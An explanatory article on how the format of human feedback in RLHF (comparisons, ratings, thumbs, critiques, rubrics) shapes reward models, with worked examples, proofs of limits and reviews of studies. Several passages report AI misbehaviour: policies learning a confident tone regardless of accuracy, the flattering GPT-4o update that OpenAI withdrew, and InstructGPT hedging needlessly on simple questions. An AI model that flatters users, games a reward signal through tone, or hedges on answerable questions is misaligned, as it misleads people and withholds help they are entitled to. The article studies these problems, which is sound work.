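# How the Format of Human Feedback Shapes What AI Systems Learn

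## What is a feedback format, and where does it enter training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their output. Developers use it on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The people who judge the answers, called annotators, are mostly paid contractors and sometimes ordinary users.

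A feedback format is the form in which a developer asks for a judgment and records it. An annotator might choose between two answers, score one from 1 to 7, click a thumbs-up, write out what is wrong, or score an answer on each of several criteria. The format matters because training uses only what is recorded. If an annotator thinks an answer reads well but doubts one of its dates, a single click doesn't record that doubt. People can also prefer an answer that sounds right to one that is right, and the choice of format may make that mistake rarer, or at least easier to find afterward.

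### From a question to a trained model

A model might give two answers to the question "Which planet in the solar system has the most moons?" Answer A is "Probably Saturn, though astronomers keep finding new moons, so it is worth checking a recent count." Answer B is "Jupiter. It is by far the largest planet, and its gravity has captured more moons than any other." A is correct, but B is more satisfying because it is stated without hedging and gives a physical reason. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes a similar pair from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments of chatbot answers. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied only "Jacob Zuma", who had left office years before. The other correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the reader to check a recent source.

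The standard route from such a pair to a trained model is the one that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe:

1. The developer starts with a language model that has learned to predict text, and trains it to imitate answers that people have written.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and an annotator judges them. This is where the format enters.
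3. The developer trains a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, so that answers the annotators liked get higher numbers. For comparisons the usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer.
4. The model from step 1 (the policy, in the field's vocabulary) writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

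No annotator judges the answers in step 4. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on 33,000 prompts and ran the reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. So if the reward model has learned to associate flat assertion with approval, its scores will favor flat assertion on questions that no annotator has read.

Developers add a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write the full reward as

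$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_0$ the model it started from, and $\beta$ a number that the developer sets. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value in their main runs, an answer that has become a thousand times as likely as it was at the start loses about 0.35 in reward (0.05 × ln 1,000). The penalty discourages the policy from settling on one stock answer, and from drifting into text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where its scores mean little. But nothing in it depends on truth. If B scores higher than A, the penalty limits how far the policy moves toward B and does nothing to turn it around.

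Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but the input is still the annotator's record.

### What each format records

In a **pairwise comparison**, an annotator chooses the better of two answers. Many interfaces add options. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, annotators could also mark a pair as equally good, which the researchers counted as half a vote each way, or as impossible to compare, in which case they dropped the pair. Other interfaces record how much better the winner is. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators mark their confidence on a nine-point scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early Anthropic project with an eight-point scale, which rules out ties because it has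 no midpoint. The project still reduced each grade to a winner and a loser before training the reward model, as others have done. A ranking produces several comparisons at once. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that a bare comparison leaves out how strongly the annotator preferred one answer, and why. It also records only which answer was judged better, not whether either was good, so it would look the same if both answers about the moons had been wrong. The criterion can be missing too. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same choice could mean different things at different stages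 of one project.

A **rating** is a score for one answer on a fixed scale. Rating two answers can show that both are bad, which comparing them cannot. A rating gives no reason for the score, and one annotator's 5 may be another's 6.

**Thumbs up or down** is a rating with two values, usually volunteered by a user. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that when rating is optional, users tend to click if a response is very good or very bad, so the clicks are a skewed sample of what users think. A user who asks a factual question, such as which planet has the most moons, also probably doesn't know the answer and would have trouble noticing that B is wrong.

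A **critique** is a written statement of what is right or wrong with an answer. It can explain the reason for a judgment, which the other formats lose, but the developer has to turn it into something a model can learn from. Metz and colleagues describe a simple way to do this, in which a program classifies the text as negative, neutral or positive and outputs −1, 0 or +1. This discards most of the useful information in the critique. A critique also rarely shows how much each fault should count. If it doesn't mention accuracy, the annotator may have checked the facts or may never have thought to check them.

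A **rubric** is a list of criteria that the annotator scores separately, and the developer then combines the scores. Stiennon and colleagues used something close to a rubric to evaluate summaries. Annotators rated coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality on seven-point scales, but they judged overall quality directly, whereas a full rubric would compute it from the other scores. The guide defined what the points meant. For example, a summary that stated anything absent from the original post, however small, could get at most 5 for accuracy. A rubric doesn't measure qualities its author left off the list, and the developer chooses the weights, even if the annotator would weigh the criteria differently.

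Here is what two annotators might record for the question about moons. One believes B, and the other knows that the answer is Saturn. The numbers are invented, and the rubric has three equally weighted criteria.

| Format | Annotator who misses the error | Annotator who catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | B is better | A is better |
| Rating, 1 to 7 | A: 3, B: 6 | A: 6, B: 2 |
| Thumbs | B: up | B: down |
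| Critique | "A dodges the question. B answers it and explains why." | "B is wrong, Saturn has more moons. A is right but could be more direct." |
| Rubric: accuracy, clarity, directness | A: 2 + 5 + 2 = 9, B: 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 | A: 7 + 5 + 2 = 14, B: 1 + 7 + 7 = 15 |

B wins in every row of the middle column. Changing the form of the question does not by itself give annotators knowledge they lack, though it may prompt them to look it up. But the format does affect how easily someone else could find the mistake later. An accuracy score of 7 for B, or praise for its explanation, gives a reviewer a specific claim to check. If the feedback is only "B is better", the reviewer cannot tell whether the annotator believed B or merely liked the tone.

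In the last cell, the annotator knows that B is wrong and gives it the lowest possible score for accuracy, but B still wins by a point because two of the three criteria reward style. If accuracy counts double, B loses 21 to 16. So even when an annotator catches an error, the rule for combining scores can make the wrong answer win.

### Reliability, validity and manipulability

"Good feedback" can mean at least three things: feedback that is reliable, valid, or hard to manipulate. Reliability is how much repeated judgments agree, whether they come from one annotator or several. Validity is how well a judgment tracks what it is meant to measure, which in the moons example is correctness. Manipulability is how much changes to an answer can shift the judgment without making the answer better.

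Reliability is the easiest to measure, because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. In the summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 72% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. Ouyang and colleagues found 73% agreement among the annotators who produced their training data. The researchers in the summarization project agreed with one another at a similar rate, 73%, on one set of comparisons, and reached about 95% when they discussed the cases. A majority vote of three annotators also averaged out some of the noise, matching the researchers' choices 77% of the time, up from 72% for one annotator.

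Averaging helps only when annotators make different errors. Suppose nine in ten annotators wrongly choose answer B. Two picked at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), a higher rate than in either project, and a majority vote of three will choose B about 97% of the time. The data would score very well on the usual quality checks even though most of the labels are wrong.

A milder version of this problem involves no factual error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something else. This annotator is consistent but measures the wrong thing. Stiennon and colleagues report a similar mismatch in an earlier summarization project, where annotators thought the model's summaries were good and researchers thought they were fairly poor. They responded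 with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular checks of agreement between annotators and researchers. Those checks test validity only if the target is the researchers' own taste, which is defensible for summaries but would not be enough for questions of fact.

Discarding inconsistent annotators is a common remedy, but the choice of whom to keep can change the conclusions drawn from the data. Ghafouri and colleagues reanalyzed human judgments from existing datasets and found that dropping the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They trained no model and had no correct verdict to compare against, so it remains unclear whether the filtered labels are better.

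Manipulability differs from the other two because the answers change during training. If the confident answers a model writes today are mostly right, annotators who judge by tone will do fairly well, and a test on those answers will show decent validity. But a policy rewarded for a confident tone can learn to use it whether or not its answers are right, and the same judgments then stop tracking correctness. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", a preference for the fluent wrong answer, among the common errors in preference data, and Metz and colleagues describe a similar bias toward answers that are long or seem expert.

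Annotators can also favor hedged answers over confident ones. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward humility about what one can know, and the trained model then hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that annotators had rewarded hedging and that the reward model picked it up, though they did not test this explanation. If they are right, answer A could also win for a bad reason, because annotators rewarded its "probably" rather than "Saturn".

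### How comparisons became the default

Pairwise comparison is older than AI. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a method for turning many judgments such as "this one is heavier" or "this statement is more extreme" into positions on a scale. The Bradley-Terry model followed in 1952.

Christiano and colleagues brought learning from human comparisons to modern reinforcement learning in 2017. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip, usually within five seconds. The system learned a reward function from these choices and trained on it, with the game's real score hidden. The researchers preferred comparisons to numerical scores because people found them easier to give in some domains and they were just as useful for learning. The experiments had no bearing on persuasive errors, because the clips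 contained no arguments.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in 2020, using about 65,000 comparisons. Annotators preferred summaries from the study's smaller model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to general requests, using about 40 contractors. Annotators ranked answers to train the reward model. They also rated answers from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, including whether an answer made things up, which the researchers used for evaluation. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, the resulting model, InstructGPT, invented material 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the untuned GPT-3, which suggests that training on people's preferences does not have to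 make a model less truthful.

Developers' practices in 2026 are only partly public. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on pairwise choices reduced to a winner and a loser and keeps ratings as supplementary data, while written critiques are little used. Some developers build the pairs from other material, for instance by pairing a highly rated answer with a lower-rated one. In mathematics, they can often skip the annotator and label the correct solution as the winner. Lambert also reports that no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods behind it, and that the mix of human and AI judgments used to train the latest models is unknown.

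An April 2025 update to ChatGPT added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal, according to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*. OpenAI withdrew the update after the model became excessively flattering. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later *expanding on sycophancy*, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had changed several things at once and said only that each may have contributed, so the effect of the clicks alone is unclear.

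## What can a learner recover from comparisons, ratings and text?

A reward model can learn only what the feedback format records, and collecting more feedback in the same format does not always provide the missing information.

### From votes and ratings to scores

The Bradley-Terry model computes the probability that an annotator picks answer A over answer B from the gap between their hidden scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

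$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance that an annotator picks A. If that chance is $P$, the gap between the scores is $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, so if 70% of annotators pick A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A 90% share implies a gap of 2.2, and 99% implies 4.6. A unanimous vote implies an infinite gap, so training would keep pushing the two scores apart unless something else limited the gap.

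The reward model learns its scores by minimizing a loss, a number that grows as its predictions fit the data worse. For one comparison the loss is

$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})}}$$

Suppose 70 of 100 annotators vote for A and 30 for B. If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the average loss is 0.69. If it scores A 0.85 higher than B, the loss falls to 0.61, its minimum. If it scores A 2 higher, the loss rises to 0.73, which is worse than giving equal scores, because each of the 30 votes for B now adds a large loss.

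Ratings need no formula for choices. The developer can train the reward model to predict the rating $v$ itself, with a squared error:

$$L = (r - v)^2$$

Predicting a numerical rating is called regression. If three annotators rate an answer 6, 6 and 3, the prediction with the lowest total squared error is the mean rating, 5.

The two losses can produce different results from the same opinions. In the moons example, the annotator who missed the error rated the correct answer, A, 3 and the wrong one, B, 6, while the one who caught it rated them 6 and 2. As comparisons, each answer gets one vote, so the best-fitting gap between their scores is zero. As ratings, they average 4.5 for A and 4 for B, so A wins by half a point because the annotator who caught the error rated the two answers further apart. That wider gap could reflect a stronger opinion or just a habit of using more of the scale,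 and we can't tell which from the ratings.

### What comparisons leave open

Adding 5 to the score of every answer to the moons question leaves the gaps between answers unchanged. The predicted choices therefore stay the same, and no amount of comparison data can distinguish the new scores from the old ones. This means scores from different prompts are not comparable. An answer that scores 3 on one question may be worse than one that scores 1 on another.

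Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on comparisons. Its scores on a standard benchmark ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and no value had a fixed meaning. Their regression models, trained on ratings from 0 to 4, typically gave scores within that range, where 4 means perfectly helpful. A developer who wants to delete every poor answer from a dataset can set a cutoff on the rating scale, but not on the Bradley-Terry scores.

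Adding a constant to all the scores on one prompt does no harm in reinforcement learning, because the policy only chooses among answers to that prompt. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this kind of ambiguity in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They show that several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even when the data are infinite. They also work out which changes to the reward leave each data source and each use of the reward unaffected, and compare them on that basis. Multiplying the scores is more troublesome than adding a constant. If annotators always agree and record only the winner, multiplying all the scores on one prompt by ten changes no comparison, but it changes how much that prompt should matter when the policy cannot do well on every prompt.

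### One serious error against many small improvements

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons of answers can always pick the best available model. Comparisons are ordinal because they record which answer is better but not by how much. Cardinal data also record the size of the difference.

In their example, two models answer three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an advantage worth 100 units. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two comparisons out of three, but A is better by 99.6 units overall. The comparison data record only which model won each prompt, so a learner can't tell from them that B's one loss outweighs its two wins.

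The proof uses two developers who agree about which answer is better on every prompt, but one cares mostly about prompt 1 and the other mostly about prompt 2. They must choose between two models, one better on prompt 1 and the other better on prompt 2. Both developers would produce the same comparisons, no matter how many were collected, so any algorithm would give them the same model, which would be wrong for one of them.

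The argument depends on trade-offs between prompts, because if one model could give the best answer to every prompt, comparisons would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that such trade-offs are common. During one run of direct preference optimization, the loss rose above its starting value on 27 of 100 validation examples even as the average loss fell. But the theorem establishes only that an algorithm must fail for some possible preferences, not how often it fails for the preferences developers actually have.

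Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, use voting theory to reach a similar conclusion. They treat training as learning which of a model's existing strategies to use on which questions. The model can't tell all questions apart, so it must use one strategy for many of them, much as an electorate must share one winner. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the best achievable model can outperform the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

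Their main example is backtracking, where a model stops and rechecks its work. On an easy problem this makes the answer slightly messier, and on a hard one it may correct a wrong answer. In a comparison, the slightly messier answer counts as a full loss. A developer can tell annotators not to penalize backtracking, but only after realizing that it is useful. A confident tone could cause the reverse problem. If it makes most answers a little more pleasant and a few badly misleading, a count of wins will favor it, even if annotators catch every misleading answer.

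### Can noisy votes or graded preferences fill the gap?

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a learner can recover distances from comparisons. If 70% of annotators prefer the winner on one prompt and 95% on another, the gaps are 0.85 and 2.94, so the second is about three and a half times as large. The impossibility proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the comparisons stay the same however the developer weighs the prompts, and under Bradley-Terry noise they would change.

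Whitfill and Slocum have two good replies. The first is that vote shares measure how easy a choice is, which is only sometimes a measure of its importance. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the vote shares are almost the same even though the stakes are very different. The second is that most datasets contain just one vote per pair, so there is no share to measure, although a reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs. A third reply is weaker. The strengths their annotators reported did not follow the logistic curve they expected from Bradley-Terry, but Bradley-Terry describes noise in repeated choices between the same two answers and doesn't require the gaps between different pairs to follow any particular curve.

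Whether preference data is sufficient also depends on the kind of noise in it. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier work suggested it might be sufficient under specific assumptions about noise, but they prove that it is still insufficient under one version of the Bradley-Terry model.

Vote shares are even harder to interpret when annotators disagree for good reasons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, points out that populations with very different welfare can produce identical comparisons. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer B and 40 prefer answer A. If everyone cares equally, B is the better choice. But with the same votes, if B's supporters would each gain 0.1 units and A's supporters would each gain 1, A is better by 40 units to 6.

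Another option is to ask how strong the preference is. A scale from "slightly better" to "much better" adds information, but the small differences are unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where people had said "much better". The steps on such a scale also have no fixed size, so the importance of "much better" may differ greatly between a medical question and a poem.

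Annotators may reveal how strong their preferences are without being asked to report this. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. Response times also depend on the annotator's speed and the task's complexity, so the method ranks comparisons by time only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one annotator. It then trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to faster choices. In simulations with artificial response times, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. *GOPO* (2026) instead trains the policy on the order of the reward model's scores, ignoring their size. This avoids relying on score gaps that the comparisons may not support, but it cannot restore the missing information about which prompts matter most.

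Whitfill and Slocum's own solution is money. They asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. The reward model then learns to make the gap between two scores equal the stated price $w$:

$$L = (r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}} - w)^2$$

With enough data, this provably finds the best model if the stated prices are accurate and an extra dollar is worth the same to an annotator whatever else they have. No money changed hands, and the researchers divided each annotator's prices by the spread of those prices to make them comparable across annotators.

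In one experiment, annotators judged three prompts on which two models differed, then said which model they preferred overall. Training, which only adjusted the mix between the two models, favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases when it used prices and 83% when it used winners alone. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the full dataset. On held-out pairs, it favored the preferred answer about as often with prices as without them (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting the pairs by price widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. The price-trained model did better where an AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classified the difference as one of substance (47.2% against 44.8%), and worse where it was one of style (55.6% against 66.7%).

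That shift is small, but it is in the right direction for anyone worried that style counts for more than content. However, none of these tests checked answers against known facts.

### Comparisons and ratings on the same data

Most comparisons of the two losses use a different dataset for each, so a difference in results could come from the prompts or the annotators. Wang and colleagues, a team mostly at NVIDIA, collected both ratings and comparisons for the same answers. Annotators first rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness and three other attributes. They then chose the better answer in each pair, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained their choice in writing. After the researchers removed near-ties and cases of strong disagreement, 7,118 pairs remained.

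The team tried three ways of training on the comparisons. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss does not use preference strength. A margin version subtracts the strength $m$ (1, 2 or 3) from the gap before computing the loss, so a "much better" answer needs a larger gap to reach the same loss. A scaled version multiplies the loss by $m$, as if the comparison appeared $m$ times in the data. If the gap is 0.85 and the annotator chose "much better" ($m = 3$), the ordinary loss is 0.36, the margin loss is 2.26 and the scaled loss is 1.07.

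The reward models were tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer chosen in advance. Some of the labels came from people and some from GPT-4. The reasoning category compares correct with incorrect answers to math and coding problems. The figures are percentages of pairs in which the model scored the better answer higher, and the overall figure averages four categories.

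| Training method | Overall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, winner only | 91.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Regression first, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 96.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in it, including the strength of each preference. They got the best result by combining the formats, training a model first on helpfulness ratings and then on the scaled comparisons. A further adjustment to its weights raised the overall figure to 94.1.

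The differences are small, however, and the plain winner-only loss instead did best in the category closest to factual correctness. We can also learn little about persuasive errors from the experiment, because the annotators had the same knowledge and saw the same answers under both formats.

The researchers then trained policies directly on the comparisons, using direct preference optimization versions of all three losses. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the three versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with margins of error of about 3 points. The strength labels made no visible difference on this test, whatever they added to the reward models.

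### Every format as a choice

Neither loss fits written feedback, or a user's decision to click a button. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one account for many kinds of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, some of which the person may never have seen listed. To interpret it, a learner needs to know the options and needs a rule, which they call a grounding, that links each option to some behavior of the AI system. The probability of choosing option $c$ is then

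$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}$$

where $\psi(c)$ is the behavior that option $c$ stands for, $r$ is its reward, and the sum runs over all the options. The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks the better option. With two answers as the options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If $\beta$ is 2, a score gap of 0.85 produces 85% agreement instead of 70%, and if it is 0.5, about 60%. Comparisons alone can't separate a careful annotator with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences, because only the product of $\beta$ and the gap affects the votes.

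The account is most useful where the literal reading of feedback, such as treating a thumbs-down as a low score, is wrong. Jeon and colleagues interpret punishment as a preference for the expected behavior over the actual one, citing evidence that people reward and punish relative to what they expected. A user who expected to read "Jupiter" might therefore give the correct answer a thumbs-down, from which a learner could infer more about the user's expectation than about the answer.

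When feedback is given in language, the person chooses among the things they could have said, and each instruction stands for all the behaviors consistent with it. A robot told not to go into the water can rule out never moving, even though that would comply, because someone who wanted that would have said so. By the same reasoning, an annotator who writes "could be more direct" probably found no larger fault worth mentioning, if they looked for one. Working out which answers a sentence refers to is the hard part, and methods of training on written critiques handle it differently.

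Feedback in every format becomes a probability, so a learner can combine formats by multiplying the probabilities, provided that each piece of feedback is independent of the others once the reward is known. The learner can also work out which format to request next. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations of good behavior were most informative at first, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

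Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, find the same pattern using a perfectly rational teacher and simple rewards. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrow down the possible rewards the most. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow them down further than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do. This is compatible with Whitfill and Slocum because the comparisons are of a different kind. Larian and colleagues let the teacher compare any two courses of action, including ones with different starting points. For a chatbot, this would mean asking annotators whether fixing the medical error on one prompt is worth more than fixing the spelling on another, which they are rarely asked. The analysis doesn't cover ratings or written critiques.

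All of this work depends on the assumption that people make random mistakes, and fewer of them when the difference is large. If 90% of annotators share the belief that the answer is Jupiter, the formula gives a gap of 2.2 in Jupiter's favor.

### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested how well an agent learns from six types of feedback in ten simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk or merging a car onto a highway. A program generated all the feedback from the task's true reward. It rated short stretches of behavior from 1 to 10, compared pairs of them, demonstrated good behavior and corrected bad behavior. It also scored whole groups of similar situations and actions, which the paper calls descriptions, and compared pairs of these groups. The researchers trained a separate reward model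 on each type of feedback and then an agent on each reward model.

Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons. The two based on groups of situations generally did best, though demonstrations came first on a swimming task. When the researchers added noise, the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons drifted further from the true reward than those trained on descriptions. Averaging all six reward models worked as well as the best single type on one running task, but on a walking task it did no better than the average type.

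A reward model's accuracy was also a poor predictor of the agent's success. On one task, the agent performed below the expert level even though the learned reward closely tracked the true reward. On another, the agent came close to the expert with a learned reward that only loosely matched the true one. So a feedback format that produces a more accurate reward model may not produce a better policy.

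The "descriptions" in this study were numbers attached to groups of situations, so their success is not evidence for written critiques. The simulation involved no people or language models, and its noise was random, so it could not have shown whether evaluators are easier to fool in one format than another.

### Annotators who want to steer the model

So far the annotators have been honest. One who wants a particular result can do better by misreporting, and the format determines how.

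With ratings, annotators can manipulate the result by exaggerating. In the moons example, honest ratings averaged 4.5 for A and 4 for B. If the annotator who favors B rates A 1 instead of 3 and B 7 instead of 6, the averages become 3.5 for A and 4.5 for B, and B wins. A fixed scale limits how far annotators can exaggerate, but stated prices have no upper limit. Dividing by each annotator's spread prevents someone from inflating every price but not from inflating a few.

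Annotators can exaggerate a preference in a ranking, but not in a single comparison. Zhao and colleagues cite work showing that standard RLHF is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule in which each answer earns a point for every answer ranked below it. Suppose three annotators rank four answers in the order A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D. A wins by 13 points to 12. If one of the two who prefer B falsely ranks A below C and D, A drops to 11 and B wins, even though that annotator ranked A and B honestly relative to each other.

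*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how false comparisons can also mislead a learner about what people value. In a version of its example, one annotator cares only about directness and another only about detail. The developer can train the model toward a balanced style, with 0.5 of each quality, or a blunt style, with 0.75 directness and no detail. The balanced style has the higher total value, 1 against 0.75, so the developer chooses it if both annotators are honest. Suppose the first annotator instead pretends to dislike detail and votes against the more detailed of any two equally direct answers. The learner concludes that detail is worth −1 to this annotator, which lowers the balanced style's apparent total value to 0.5. The developer then chooses the blunt style, and the first annotator's actual benefit rises from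 0.5 to 0.75.

In the worst case, one such annotator can destroy almost all the value for everyone else by pretending to care a great deal about a quality that matters to nobody. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a method that never lets an annotator gain by lying may achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible total benefit, where $k$ is the number of annotators. With 40 annotators, about as many as worked on InstructGPT, that is 2.5%. This limit comes from a classic theorem that, with three or more possible outcomes, a voting rule nobody can manipulate has to let one voter decide everything.

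As a compromise, the researchers propose an algorithm that estimates separately how much each annotator values each quality, takes the median of those estimates, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat off. The more comparisons each annotator provides, the less any of them can gain by lying. This guarantee assumes that the model can vary each quality independently, which is doubtful for language, where more detail usually means more length. The work consists of proofs, without experiments on human annotators or trained models, and doesn't show how often annotators try to steer a model in practice.

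The median limits the effect of exaggerated ratings because it ignores how extreme they are, but it also ignores how extreme sincere ratings are. Suppose three annotators each rate a correct answer 5. Two of them rate a wrong answer 6, and the third, who has spotted a serious error, rates it 1. The correct answer has the higher mean (5 versus 4.3), but the wrong answer has the higher median (6 versus 5).

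## Do ratings and comparisons of the same answers agree?

Developers sometimes turn ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner. This assumes that annotators would pick the same answer if asked to choose between the two. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this assumption and found that ratings and comparisons disagreed on about 60% of pairs.

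Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One group rated each answer separately from 1 to 7, while another compared the two answers and chose one or called them equal. The researchers told both groups to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own judgment. For each item, the researchers combined three people's judgments, rounding the mean rating to a whole number and taking the majority vote on comparisons. An AI judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did both tasks for about 42,000 pairs.

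The formats disagreed on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures, but its tables are clear.) The human results, as percentages of all pairs, were:

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer wins | Comparison: second answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: first answer higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
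| Ratings: second answer higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

### Most of the disagreement is about ties

In 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2%. The overall disagreement rate therefore overstates the conflict, since only opposite winners would train a reward model to prefer the opposite answer.

Several details of the study affected the number of ties. About 80% of the answers got a rating above 4, so many pairs had the same score, and rounding the means added more ties. But the comparison form labeled its tie option "Use Sparingly". If three people gave three different verdicts on a comparison, the researchers picked one at random.

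GPT-3.5-Turbo had no tie option in comparisons, so the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice flipped, which happened for 47% of pairs. A flip may be a reasonable sign that two answers are close. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which tested AI judges on school texts and student essays, found that inconsistent verdicts were concentrated among close pairs, although every model also flipped on some pairs that people had ranked far apart.

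A model also learns nothing from a tied pair under the usual comparison loss, a problem that *What Is Missing* (2026) raises about numerical ratings in general. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings tied on 57% of pairs, so a developer who converted them to comparisons would have to discard those pairs. Training on the ratings directly would keep them.

But even with allowance for ties, the agreement is poor. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. If we matched the rating verdicts with the comparison verdicts at random, keeping each verdict as common as it was, the formats would agree on 33% of pairs (0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371). They actually agreed on 40.6%, so

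$$\kappa = \frac{0.406 - 0.330}{1 - 0.330} \approx 0.11$$

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, kappa is 0.06. On the pairs where both formats produced a winner, they picked the same one 66% of the time for people and 62% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, when a coin flip would give about 50%.

### How much of it is ordinary noise?

People disagree with one another, and with themselves, even when the format stays the same. To isolate the effect of the format, the researchers would have needed to measure how often repeated judgments in the same format disagreed, but they report no such baseline. The raters and the comparers were also different people, 13 in each group, so whenever the format changed, the annotators changed too.

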